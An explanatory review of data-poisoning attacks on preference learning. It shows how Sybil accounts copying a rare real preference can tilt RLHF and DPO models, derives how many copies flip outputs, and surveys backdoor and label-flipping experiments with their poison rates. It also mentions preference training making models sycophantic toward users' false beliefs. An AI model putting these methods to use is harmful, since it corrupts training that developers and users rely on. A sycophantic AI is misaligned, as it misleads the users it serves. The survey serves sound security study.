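# Amplifying real but rare human preferences as an attack on preference learning

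## What the attack is and how models learn from human preferences

Chatbots, image generators and recommender systems learn what people want from ratings, votes and choices between outputs. An amplification attack distorts that learning by adding feedback that copies a rare but real preference, making that preference seem more common than it is. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data, but it is unusual because the attacker does not have to invent a preference.

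Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users sincerely prefer answers about minor illness that suggest a herbal remedy before a medicine. When 1,000 users compare an answer of this kind with one that suggests a medicine first, 50 pick the herbal answer. A seller of herbal supplements then opens 200 accounts and uses each one to vote for the herbal answer too. The developer now counts 250 votes for it out of 1,200, so a preference held by 5% of users appears to be held by about 21%. A reviewer who read the 250 votes one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

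### From votes to a trained model

Training a system on such feedback is called preference learning. The best-known form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, the developer teaches a raw language model, which can only continue a text, to answer questions. Second, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, over many such pairs, and the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model rates the quality of any answer with a single number. Third, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards those that score well.

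To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, write it like this, with R(x) for the score of answer x:

Pr(y preferred to x) = e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people split evenly between two answers, the scores come out equal, and the more lopsided the split, the wider the gap. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, and the attack needs no other weakness. Ten votes from one operator have exactly the same effect on R as ten votes from ten strangers.

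Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same pairs and adjusts the language model itself, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, β sets how strongly the pair counts, and r is the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than it was under a frozen reference model. This is Bradley–Terry again, with r in place of the reward. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does without pairs: it needs only single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and makes the liked ones likelier and the disliked ones less likely. Dropping the reward model does not close the opening. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, poisoned models through ordinary user votes under both methods.

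The attack does not reach one large part of modern training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward the model for being right and don't use human preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that an attacker cannot insert false preference labels into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm developers often use with such checks, if no outside labels enter the training. The protection comes from the checkable reward rather than the algorithm. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, could poison image generators that used a variant of GRPO because the scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences. So the attack affects how models handle tone, taste, judgement and contested questions, but hardly affects whether their proofs are valid.

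### Where outsiders can put feedback in

Attackers have the widest access to preference data through the product itself. In 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users can leave under the company's chatbot messages. They call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", yet they did no major filtering of the training data and relied on a separate safety reward to keep the model in check. The coding company Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.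 An operator attacking a system like that could soon see whether the copies were working.

An attacker can also work through hired annotators. Wu and colleagues point out that the attacker can sign up on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, get in through an outsourcing firm, or pay some of the existing annotators.

Companies also get data from public comparison sites. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page last updated in April 2026, the site shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found, in simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, that an attacker could move models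 up the ranking with only hundreds of new votes. The simulated attack targeted the leaderboard rather than any model's training.

Preference votes are also shared as datasets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* contains 128,287 comparisons under an open licence. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 100,000 public datasets of all kinds on Hugging Face, a repository for models and data. A developer who trains on a shared preference dataset relies on the votes its original voters cast, and usually has no way to find out who they were.

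Outsiders can't easily judge how much each route matters at the leading companies. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that the companies treat this data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about it. Planting 200 people in an agency is probably harder than planting 200 accounts on a free chatbot, because the agency knows whom it pays.

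### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

An amplifier needs very little control over training. In the setting that Hillel and colleagues study, the attacker picks the prompt and votes on the answers the model writes, but never touches the training code or anyone else's data. An amplifier can ask ordinary questions, wait for the kind of answer that the minority likes, and vote it up. This takes many votes, which usually requires Sybil accounts, which one actor runs and presents as different people. Money and effort limit how many accounts the attacker can run. Wu and colleagues list the costs of creating accounts, renting a botnet and bribing annotators. That spending determines the poison rate, which is the attacker's share of the training data. The rate in the herbal example is high, at 200 out of 1,200, or about 17%.

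Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's design and the whole dataset from attackers who don't know the design and know at most part of the data. This difference matters a lot to an attacker looking for the few labels whose reversal does the most damage, but less to one who amplifies a minority's real preferences. That attacker mainly needs to know what the minority likes, on which questions, how strongly, and how its members vote on everything else. Forums and open vote datasets are reasonable places to learn this.

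The attacker wants to promote or demote some kind of output. The supplement seller, for example, wants sales. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that poisoned data could bias reward models trained on public feedback towards particular demographic groups, political entities or unscientific points of view. All of these have sincere supporters somewhere, whose preferences an attacker could amplify. The method can only promote what somebody already wants. If nobody prefers answers that leak passwords, the attacker has no such preferences to copy.

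### Attacks that look similar

Most research on poisoned preferences concerns false-preference attacks, in which the added or altered feedback records preferences that nobody sincerely holds. Wu and colleagues let their attacker reverse a limited number of labels in an existing dataset, so that a record of someone choosing A becomes a record of the same person choosing B. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also limits the attacker to a fixed dataset, with no new comparisons. An amplifier instead leaves the existing records unchanged and adds new ones. The attack studied by Hillel and colleagues is closer to amplification because the attacker adds votes through the normal interface, but those votes endorse made-up claims, such as claims about a fictional animal called a wag.

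A planted vote is a copy of a real preference if someone in the population holds that opinion, and a fabrication if no one does, so the data alone cannot show which it is. Wu and colleagues observe that even manual screening cannot reliably catch reversed labels, because each one may be an unusual opinion.

Another family of attacks leaves the labels correct and alters the content. Researchers call an attack "clean label" when a human judge would agree with the label on every altered item. BadReward, by Duan and colleagues, is a clean-label attack on image generators. It changes a harmless picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture of a concept the attacker has chosen. Annotators see the altered picture next to a visibly worse one and honestly prefer it. The reward model then gives higher scores to the attacker's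 concept, which the annotators never saw. Amplified votes also carry labels that a human judge could accept, but their content is genuine, so checking for doctored images or text would not detect them.

Someone can steer a model even when every vote is honest and every voter is a separate person. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which people judge which items. In its example, past answers suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political ones unsafe. If the collector gives Alice the health item and Bob the political one, both items will probably look less safe than if the assignments were swapped. Each person still answers honestly and does the same amount of work. Only an insider who controls assignments can do this, whereas any member of the public with enough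 accounts can amplify a preference.

### The false part is a headcount

Each record in an amplified dataset reflects a preference that somebody holds, but the records come from fewer separate people than they appear to. The developer therefore overestimates the preference's prevalence, which is its true share in the population. Filters that examine feedback one item at a time can detect little, because no single record shows how many people contributed. A filter that removes the copies tends to remove the feedback of the original 50 people too.

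"A preference that somebody holds" is a slight oversimplification, however, because annotators can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where the same annotator scored similar prompts and responses at least 15 points apart. The median annotator did so on more than half of the similar pairs they rated in the PRISM dataset, and on roughly a third in PluriHarms. A language model judged which prompts were similar, so some of those gaps may be sensible reactions to questions that really differed. Still, a figure like "5% of users prefer this" is less certain than it sounds, and a careless operator's copies could well be more consistent than the people they imitate.

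### Few people agree, or few people are asked

A preference can be rare because few people share it, as in the herbal example, where 950 people out of 1,000 chose the other answer. An attacker would have to add 901 copies to make it the majority. A preference can also be rare in the data because hardly anyone was asked. If only one annotator has judged a pair of answers, two copies of the opposite judgement are enough to outvote that person.

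It is normal for each comparison to get only a few votes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF model, and that most comparisons went to just one of them to save money. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would often have given a different answer. Datasets that collect several opinions on purpose still have only a few per pair. Of the two in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), one has four annotations per pair and the other has three to five. Five copies of an opposing vote would outvote four annotators who all agreed. On Arena, voters write their own prompts, and the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that those prompts almost never recur, so there will rarely be an honest vote on the same item as a planted one.

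Voluntary reactions are even sparser. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. To get enough positive examples, they raised the share of hearts to 10% of the training data, which gave each heart roughly a hundred times as much weight, relative to the messages without one, as it had in the raw traffic. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand messages receive one heart on average, so a single planted heart would double the count.

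Reward models partly reduce this problem because they apply what they learned from similar prompts. If honest users have voted often on herbal remedies for colds, two planted votes about a cough will probably change little. The easiest targets are subjects on which almost nobody has voted, such as a product released last week or the politics of a small country whose language few annotators speak.

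## How extra copies of a rare preference change the reward and the model

It is easiest to see what copies do by starting with a single pair of answers. In the herbal example, let N be the number of honest votes, p the prevalence of the rare preference and m the number of copies. If the honest voters are a fair sample of users, pN of them choose the herbal answer and (1 − p)N choose the medicine. Each copy adds one vote to the herbal side, so the developer sees a herbal share of

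q = (pN + m) / (N + m)

If nothing else constrains the scores, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts exactly the share in the data, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

R(herbal) − R(medicine) = log(q / (1 − q)) = log((pN + m) / ((1 − p)N))

A gap of zero is a tie, and a negative gap favours the medicine. Extra copies increase the numerator of the last fraction but don't change the denominator, which is the number of honest votes for the medicine.

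With 1,000 honest votes and a prevalence of 5%, the gap starts at log(50/950), or −2.94. Adding 188 copies raises the herbal share to 20% and the gap to −1.38, more than halfway to a tie. But the herbal answer only gets the higher reward once pN + m is greater than (1 − p)N, which means m must be greater than (1 − 2p)N. Here that takes 901 copies, the figure given earlier, for a poison rate of about 47%. Someone who could reverse existing votes would need only 451 reversals, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

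The first copies change the reward gap most. Doubling the votes for the herbal answer adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the gap, whether that takes 50 copies or 500. In this example, the first copy changes the gap about 19 times as much as the 901st.

The number of copies an attacker needs depends on how many honest votes this pair has, so a huge dataset gives no protection by itself. If only ten people have judged the pair and one of them chose the herbal answer, nine copies give it a majority of ten votes to nine. Ten people drawn at random from a population with 5% prevalence include no holder of the preference about 60% of the time, and the attacker then needs eleven copies. With no votes for the herbal answer, its log-odds have no finite value and only some extra penalty on large scores keeps its reward from falling without limit, so the first copy has a large effect.

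Developers who collect several votes per pair often train only on the majority label, a practice that *Diverging Preferences* describes as standard. Suppose three annotators choose the medicine and one chooses the herbal answer. Adding one copy of the herbal vote leaves the label unchanged, a second makes a tie, and a third reverses the label used to train the reward model.

### From the reward to the model's answers

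Users see the trained model's answers, so the next step is to work out how a change in the reward changes those. Developers usually train the language model to score well while keeping it close to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as a trade-off:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is that probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, and is the same β as in the DPO loss. The penalty keeps the model giving the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately, and helps stop it from settling on one high-scoring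 answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two answers, dividing one probability by the other removes Z and leaves

odds of the herbal answer = reference odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives that both RLHF and DPO raise the odds in the vote to the power 1/β. If β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the herbal answer exactly as often as people voted for it. If β is 0.5 with the same reference model, training squares the odds, so the herbal answer has a probability of about 0.3% before the attack and about 6% after 188 copies are added.

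The table carries the example further. It assumes 1,000 honest votes, 5% prevalence and a reference model with no leaning either way.

| Copies added | Herbal share of votes | Reward gap | Herbal answers at β = 0.5 | Herbal answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −2.94 | 0.3% | below 0.0001% |
| 50 | 9.5% | −2.25 | 1.1% | below 0.0001% |
| 188 | 20% | −1.38 | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 37% | −0.55 | 25% | 0.4% |
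| 728 | 45% | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |
| 900 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,112 | 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last column is closer to normal practice than the one before it. At β = 0.1, the first 188 copies make the herbal answer almost six million times as likely, but it still appears in only about one in a million replies, too rarely for anyone to notice, including the supplement seller. Most of the visible change comes between about 700 and 1,100 copies. At β = 0.01, that range is narrower. The herbal answer's probability is about 2% after 863 copies and 98% after 76 more.

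### Why the effect has a threshold

A β below 1 makes the herbal answer rarer in the model's output than in the data if it has less than half of the votes, and more common if it has more than half. This hurts honest minorities even without an attacker. At β = 0.1, a view held by 20% of voters almost disappears from the output. If an attacker pushes a rare view past half of the votes, the model gives it far more often than even its inflated share of the votes would suggest.

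*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". In its example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the trained model gives only the majority's answer. An attacker needs far fewer copies to reverse a close split like this than to reverse the herbal question. If 490 people out of 1,000 hold the losing view and β is 0.01, adding 40 copies raises the probability of their answer from about 2% to about 98%. The poison rate is then under 4%, although a view held by 49% of people is not rare.

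These figures describe the exact optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues discuss early stopping as a remedy but conclude that it can't entirely remove the skew, because the target itself is skewed. They also cite earlier measurements in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, so something like collapse happens in practice.

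Real reward models may make the threshold steeper. They are supposed to give two answers a small reward gap when people are split and a large one when people agree. *Diverging Preferences* found that several reward models gave disputed pairs gaps much like those on pairs where annotators agreed. One Bradley–Terry model, trained on majority labels, gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. If a reward model responds to a narrow majority much as it does to a large one, an attacker who barely gets past half could receive nearly the full benefit.

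The threshold also depends on the reference model. Suppose that before preference training the model gives the herbal answer only 1% of the time. To bring it to even odds at β = 0.5, the attacker needs about 9,400 copies instead of 900. At β = 0.1 the number is about 1,450, and at β = 0.01 it is about 945. So a developer who optimises hard for the reward, by using a small β, loses most of the protection that the low starting rate would have provided. If the model already gives the herbal answer more than half the time, the attacker needs fewer than 900 copies.

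### One reward for people who disagree

People who agree on the best of several chatbot answers may disagree about the rest. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry reward to them, the reward ranks the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of votes against each of the others. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the person is. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

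Borda count has a property that helps an amplifier. Add a third answer to the herbal example, which advises waiting for the illness to pass. Suppose the 950 users in the majority rank the medicine first, the herbal remedy second and waiting last. The 50 in the minority distrust medicines, so they rank the herbal remedy first, waiting second and the medicine last. Let s be the minority's share after copying. Adding up each answer's vote shares against its two rivals gives

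- herbal: s + 1, because everyone prefers it to waiting
- medicine: 2(1 − s)
- waiting: s

The herbal answer ranks first once s exceeds one third, which takes 426 copies instead of 901. Each copied account must vote on all three pairs, so the attacker casts 1,278 votes but needs fewer than half as many accounts. The medicine still beats both the herbal answer and waiting by two to one in direct comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the possibility that an option beats every other option head-to-head and still loses among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

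The shortcut depends on the minority ranking the medicine last. If they ranked it second, the attacker would again need more than half of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The classic trick is to rank a strong rival last, regardless of one's real opinion of it. The attacker can get the same benefit without lying, because some people who like herbal remedies probably do like medicine least, and the attacker can copy their rankings.

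The pooled reward also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

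Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling votes in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. One trained on all of those votes plus the helpfulness votes did so for 25.1%. The helpfulness votes were sincere, but adding them weakened the effect of the harmlessness votes, much as an amplifier's votes would weaken the effect of other annotators' votes.

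### How optimisation enlarges a bias in sincere feedback

There is a well-studied case in which training makes a bias in honest feedback larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why preference training can make models more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. Their mathematics covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, so it applies to recommending a herbal remedy too. If P is the probability that the reference model shows the behaviour on a given prompt, training changes that probability by

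P(1 − P) × (A − B) / Z

where A is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers that show the behaviour, B is the same average over its other answers, and Z is the normalising number from before. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when A is larger than B. The factor P(1 − P) is close to zero when the reference model almost never shows the behaviour, so there has to be something to amplify.

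When optimisation is weak, comparing A with B means comparing average rewards. Shapira and colleagues relate these averages to the votes by averaging the log-odds of the votes over every pair of one answer with the behaviour and one without. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, answers with the behaviour get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

Log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided losses. Suppose one herbal answer faces ten rivals that the reference model is equally likely to give, with 100 votes on each pair. It beats nine of them by 60 votes to 40 and loses to the tenth by 98 to 2. Its average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation makes it less common. One extra vote for the herbal answer against the tenth rival raises its total there from 2 to 3 and makes the average positive. An attacker would gain least from adding copies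 to pairs where the herbal answer already does well. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards dominate, and the tenth rival would still easily beat the herbal answer.

Their experiments used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and made it more accurate on those where correction had.

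This study shows on real reward models that the direction of a bias in the reward predicts the direction in which optimisation moves the answers. This supports an important step in the argument about amplification even though nobody planted votes in the study, because the optimiser receives no information about where the bias came from. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, as the researchers acknowledge, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

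### Why an attacker can win one question at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that pooled RLHF affects people's welfare, on average, in the same way as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the people who labelled it and answers as that person would. If people's choices are perfectly consistent, RLHF becomes a form of issue-by-issue voting, in which each person's weight on a question is the share of its labels they supplied.

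Each copy the attacker adds is another entry in the lottery. After 188 copies, the lottery has a 20% chance of picking someone who wants the herbal answer. Because each question has its own vote, the attacker can add all the copies to questions about colds, where they aren't diluted no matter how many people use the chatbot for other things.

This lottery is proportional and has no threshold, unlike the results in the table above, because the two analyses turn rewards into answers differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed model chooses between two answers with the same probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for people, which is equivalent to β = 1 with a neutral reference model. Training at β = 0.1 would reduce the same 20% to one reply in a million. The proportional result is therefore a better guide to what the reward model learns than to what a heavily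 optimised chatbot does.

They also found that in the limit of perfectly consistent choices, issue-by-issue voting is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by voting against their own preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues found an incentive to misreport because they considered a ranking of many answers, where a vote on one pair can change the outcome for another. Neither result protects against copies. Strategyproofness assumes that each person's weight is fixed, and an amplifier increases that weight by appearing many times. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that ordinary RLHF sets the weights implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool.

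### When comparisons share parameters

The calculations so far mostly set each pair's rewards from the votes on that pair alone. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, so honest votes about colds can weaken the effect of planted votes about coughs. Suppose 1,000 people have judged the herbal answer for colds, with 50 in favour, and ten have judged it for coughs, with one in favour. If the reward model treats the two questions as unrelated, nine copies of the favourable vote are enough to win the cough question. If it has a single parameter for how good herbal advice is, it pools all the votes, and nine copies raise the herbal share only from 5.0% to 5.9%. The attacker would then need 909 copies to win, but would win both questions at once.

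Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. The sharing that protects a rarely judged question also lets a successful attack spread to prompts the attacker never voted on. How far it spreads in a deployed product depends on what the model treats as similar, which can't be calculated from the formulas.

Shared parameters can also make the reward contradict the votes. In the simplest version, the reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that Bradley–Terry learning in such a model fails basic requirements for a fair voting rule and can give the lower reward to an answer that every voter prefers.

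*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example of how few rankings such a model can express. Three answers sit on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is a single weight times the position. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order. The model cannot produce the other four possible rankings, so if most people prefer the middle answer to both of the others, no amount of honest data will make the model rank it first. Violations also occur in real preference data, and the paper's method reduced them by about 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit on a dataset called Machine Deliberation.

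Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how large the model's weights can grow. The limit arises when voters disagree, because Bradley–Terry training penalises large reward differences on the disputed pairs. The model therefore has to divide a finite amount of weight among the ways in which answers can differ. Differences that appear in many comparisons have more influence over this division, and so do pairs whose answers are far apart in their features. This suggests that adding many copies of a preference for herbal remedies could both promote herbal remedies and, by making one kind of comparison more common, draw weight away from some unrelated quality, perhaps one that everybody wants.

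Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the unanimity failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. The proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how often a large reward model runs into one. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. An attacker who adds thousands of similar comparisons makes the coverage less even.

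The basic scaling rule also holds in at least one model with shared parameters. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to make a learner adopt a chosen behaviour. With linear rewards, identical copies of one well-chosen comparison are enough, and the paper's upper bound on the number of copies grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset, as (1 − 2p)N does. The paper's attacker knows the whole training setup and can construct any comparison. An amplifier can only copy preferences that somebody sincerely holds, and the most effective comparison may be one that no real person would endorse.

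## Experiments that poison preference data

The formulas give the number of copies an attacker would need in an idealised system. Experiments on real reward models and chatbots give a rough idea of how much planted feedback it takes to change a trained model. Nearly all of these experiments used false preferences, so whether a result applies to amplification depends largely on whether a sincere person could have given the same feedback.

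Many of the experiments also reverse existing labels, whereas an amplifier adds new ones. An amplifier needs about two copies to match each reversal, as in the herbal example, so an experiment that reverses 5% of the labels corresponds roughly to adding copies equal to 10% of the dataset.

### The first attacks, in 2023 and 2024

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost more because companies usually charge for chatbots by the length of the text. Their method, RankPoison, starts from pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose answers get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, then reverses the labels of those with the greatest difference in length. The researchers reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset this way. After RLHF, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean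 model to 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when the researchers reversed labels chosen at random from pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

The original labels recorded which answer was less harmful. Many people would honestly pick the longer of two answers that are about equally safe, so most of the planted labels are believable. Wang and colleagues included the near-tie step to protect the model's safety training, but it also made the attack look more like amplification, although a preference for longer answers is not especially rare.

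Wu and colleagues reversed labels to promote a chosen outcome. In a test on safety training for a language model, reversing 0.3% of the labels gave nearly 100% success. In many of their other tests, on simulated robots, Atari games and recommendations, the attacker had to reverse between 1% and 10%. One of their simplest methods, reversing the comparisons that most resembled the target outcome, sometimes beat a much more elaborate one. An amplifier could also concentrate on comparisons close to the target. Someone could easily give a reversed recommendation vote in good faith, but it is harder to imagine many people sincerely giving a reversed safety label.

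In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to preference data, as an amplifier would, to make a chatbot mention a subject such as Coca-Cola, Shell or refugees in a flattering or hostile way. They used another language model to rewrite good answers to include the mention. In many of the planted comparisons, the rewritten answer was labelled as better than one that annotators had rejected. The planted comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. Between 80% and 95% of the time, the poisoned reward models scored the rewritten answers above the ones people had originally preferred.

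Poisoning explains only part of that. On the larger dataset, which came from Reddit votes, a clean reward model already favoured the rewritten answers about 65% of the time. On the smaller one, a clean model favoured them 22% of the time, so the planted pairs made much more difference there. The researchers then had the chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the highest-scoring one. In most of the experiments, one round of this training doubled the frequency of the wanted mentions.

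Many people sincerely like Coca-Cola or dislike Shell, but few of them would want a chatbot to mention the company when answering an unrelated question. Ordinary voters also can't write the answers they vote on. An amplifier could copy Coca-Cola drinkers' votes on questions about soft drinks, but would probably find few sincere votes for mentioning Coca-Cola in answers to unrelated questions.

### From 0.5% of the data to 25%

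Poison rates vary widely across later studies. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues report one of the lowest in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025). They planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They added the trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels there, so the model learned to prefer the harmful answer whenever the trigger appeared. Earlier researchers had needed to poison at least 4% of the data to plant such a backdoor under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. With DPO, 0.5% was enough, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons.

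Much of that difference comes from which comparisons the attacker poisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model, then poisoned the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model with 0.5% of its labels poisoned in this way averaged 3.42. When the poisoned labels were chosen at random, the average was 2.26 at 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%. So a DPO attacker who chooses at random needs to poison about as much data as the PPO attackers did.

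The attacker needs to know the model to choose comparisons well. The most influential 0.5% of comparisons overlapped by only 22% between the language models Mistral and Gemma, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

The attack also needed much less poisoned data with a trigger. Without one, the researchers had to poison 25% of the data, carefully chosen, to match the effect of poisoning 50% chosen at random. A lower β made models easier to poison, in line with the formulas.

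Nobody sincerely prefers harmful answers only when a question ends with a particular phrase, but some real preferences apply to only one subject, such as herbal remedies for colds, and the subject can work as a natural trigger. An amplifier with a narrow aim may therefore need less data than the no-trigger figures suggest. Choosing the most influential pairs is less likely to work for an amplifier, because the comparisons that a clean model predicts with the most confidence are probably those that the fewest people would sincerely reverse, which leaves few real preferences to copy.

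*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested backdoors in several stages of training, triggered by the ordinary sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning only the reward model's data, at a rate of 5%, had almost no effect after PPO. Poisoning only the DPO data with randomly chosen examples gave 100% success, but at a rate of 2% rather than 0.5%.

The attacks were far stronger in combination. The researchers also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns by imitating example answers. Clean preference training afterwards seemed to remove the backdoor. But when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, roughly 22 examples, and up to 1% of the DPO data, the success rate was close to 100%. Under PPO, poisoning both stages also worked, although poisoning either one alone had little effect.

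This is probably because the earlier poisoning makes the model somewhat more likely to give the harmful answer, which preference training can then reinforce. The reference model's starting rate mattered in the same way in the herbal example. The planted labels are not evidence of sincere preferences, because they favour harmful answers only when the trigger is present.

### Getting the same reward with fewer labels

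An attacker who can only reverse labels may be able to reach the same result with fewer of them. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from a reward model that is a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features. Bradley–Terry training on such a model uses the labels only through a total, in which each comparison adds the difference between its two answers' features, weighted by its label. Two sets of labels with the same total therefore produce the same reward. If Φ is the matrix of feature differences, ζ is the change the attacker makes to the labels and ζ₀ is the change made by some existing attack, the attacker looks for the smallest ζ such that

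Φζ = Φζ₀

while keeping every label within its allowed range. A large dataset with relatively few features has many solutions, and some are cheaper than the original attack.

The researchers applied this to RankPoison with 5% of the labels reversed. The attacker needed 8–13% fewer reversals on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20–30% fewer on one of about 161,000. The number did not fall on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where the models had more features than there were training comparisons. The reduced attack was weaker in some cases. On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer than those of a clean model, while the reduced attack made them 27% longer.

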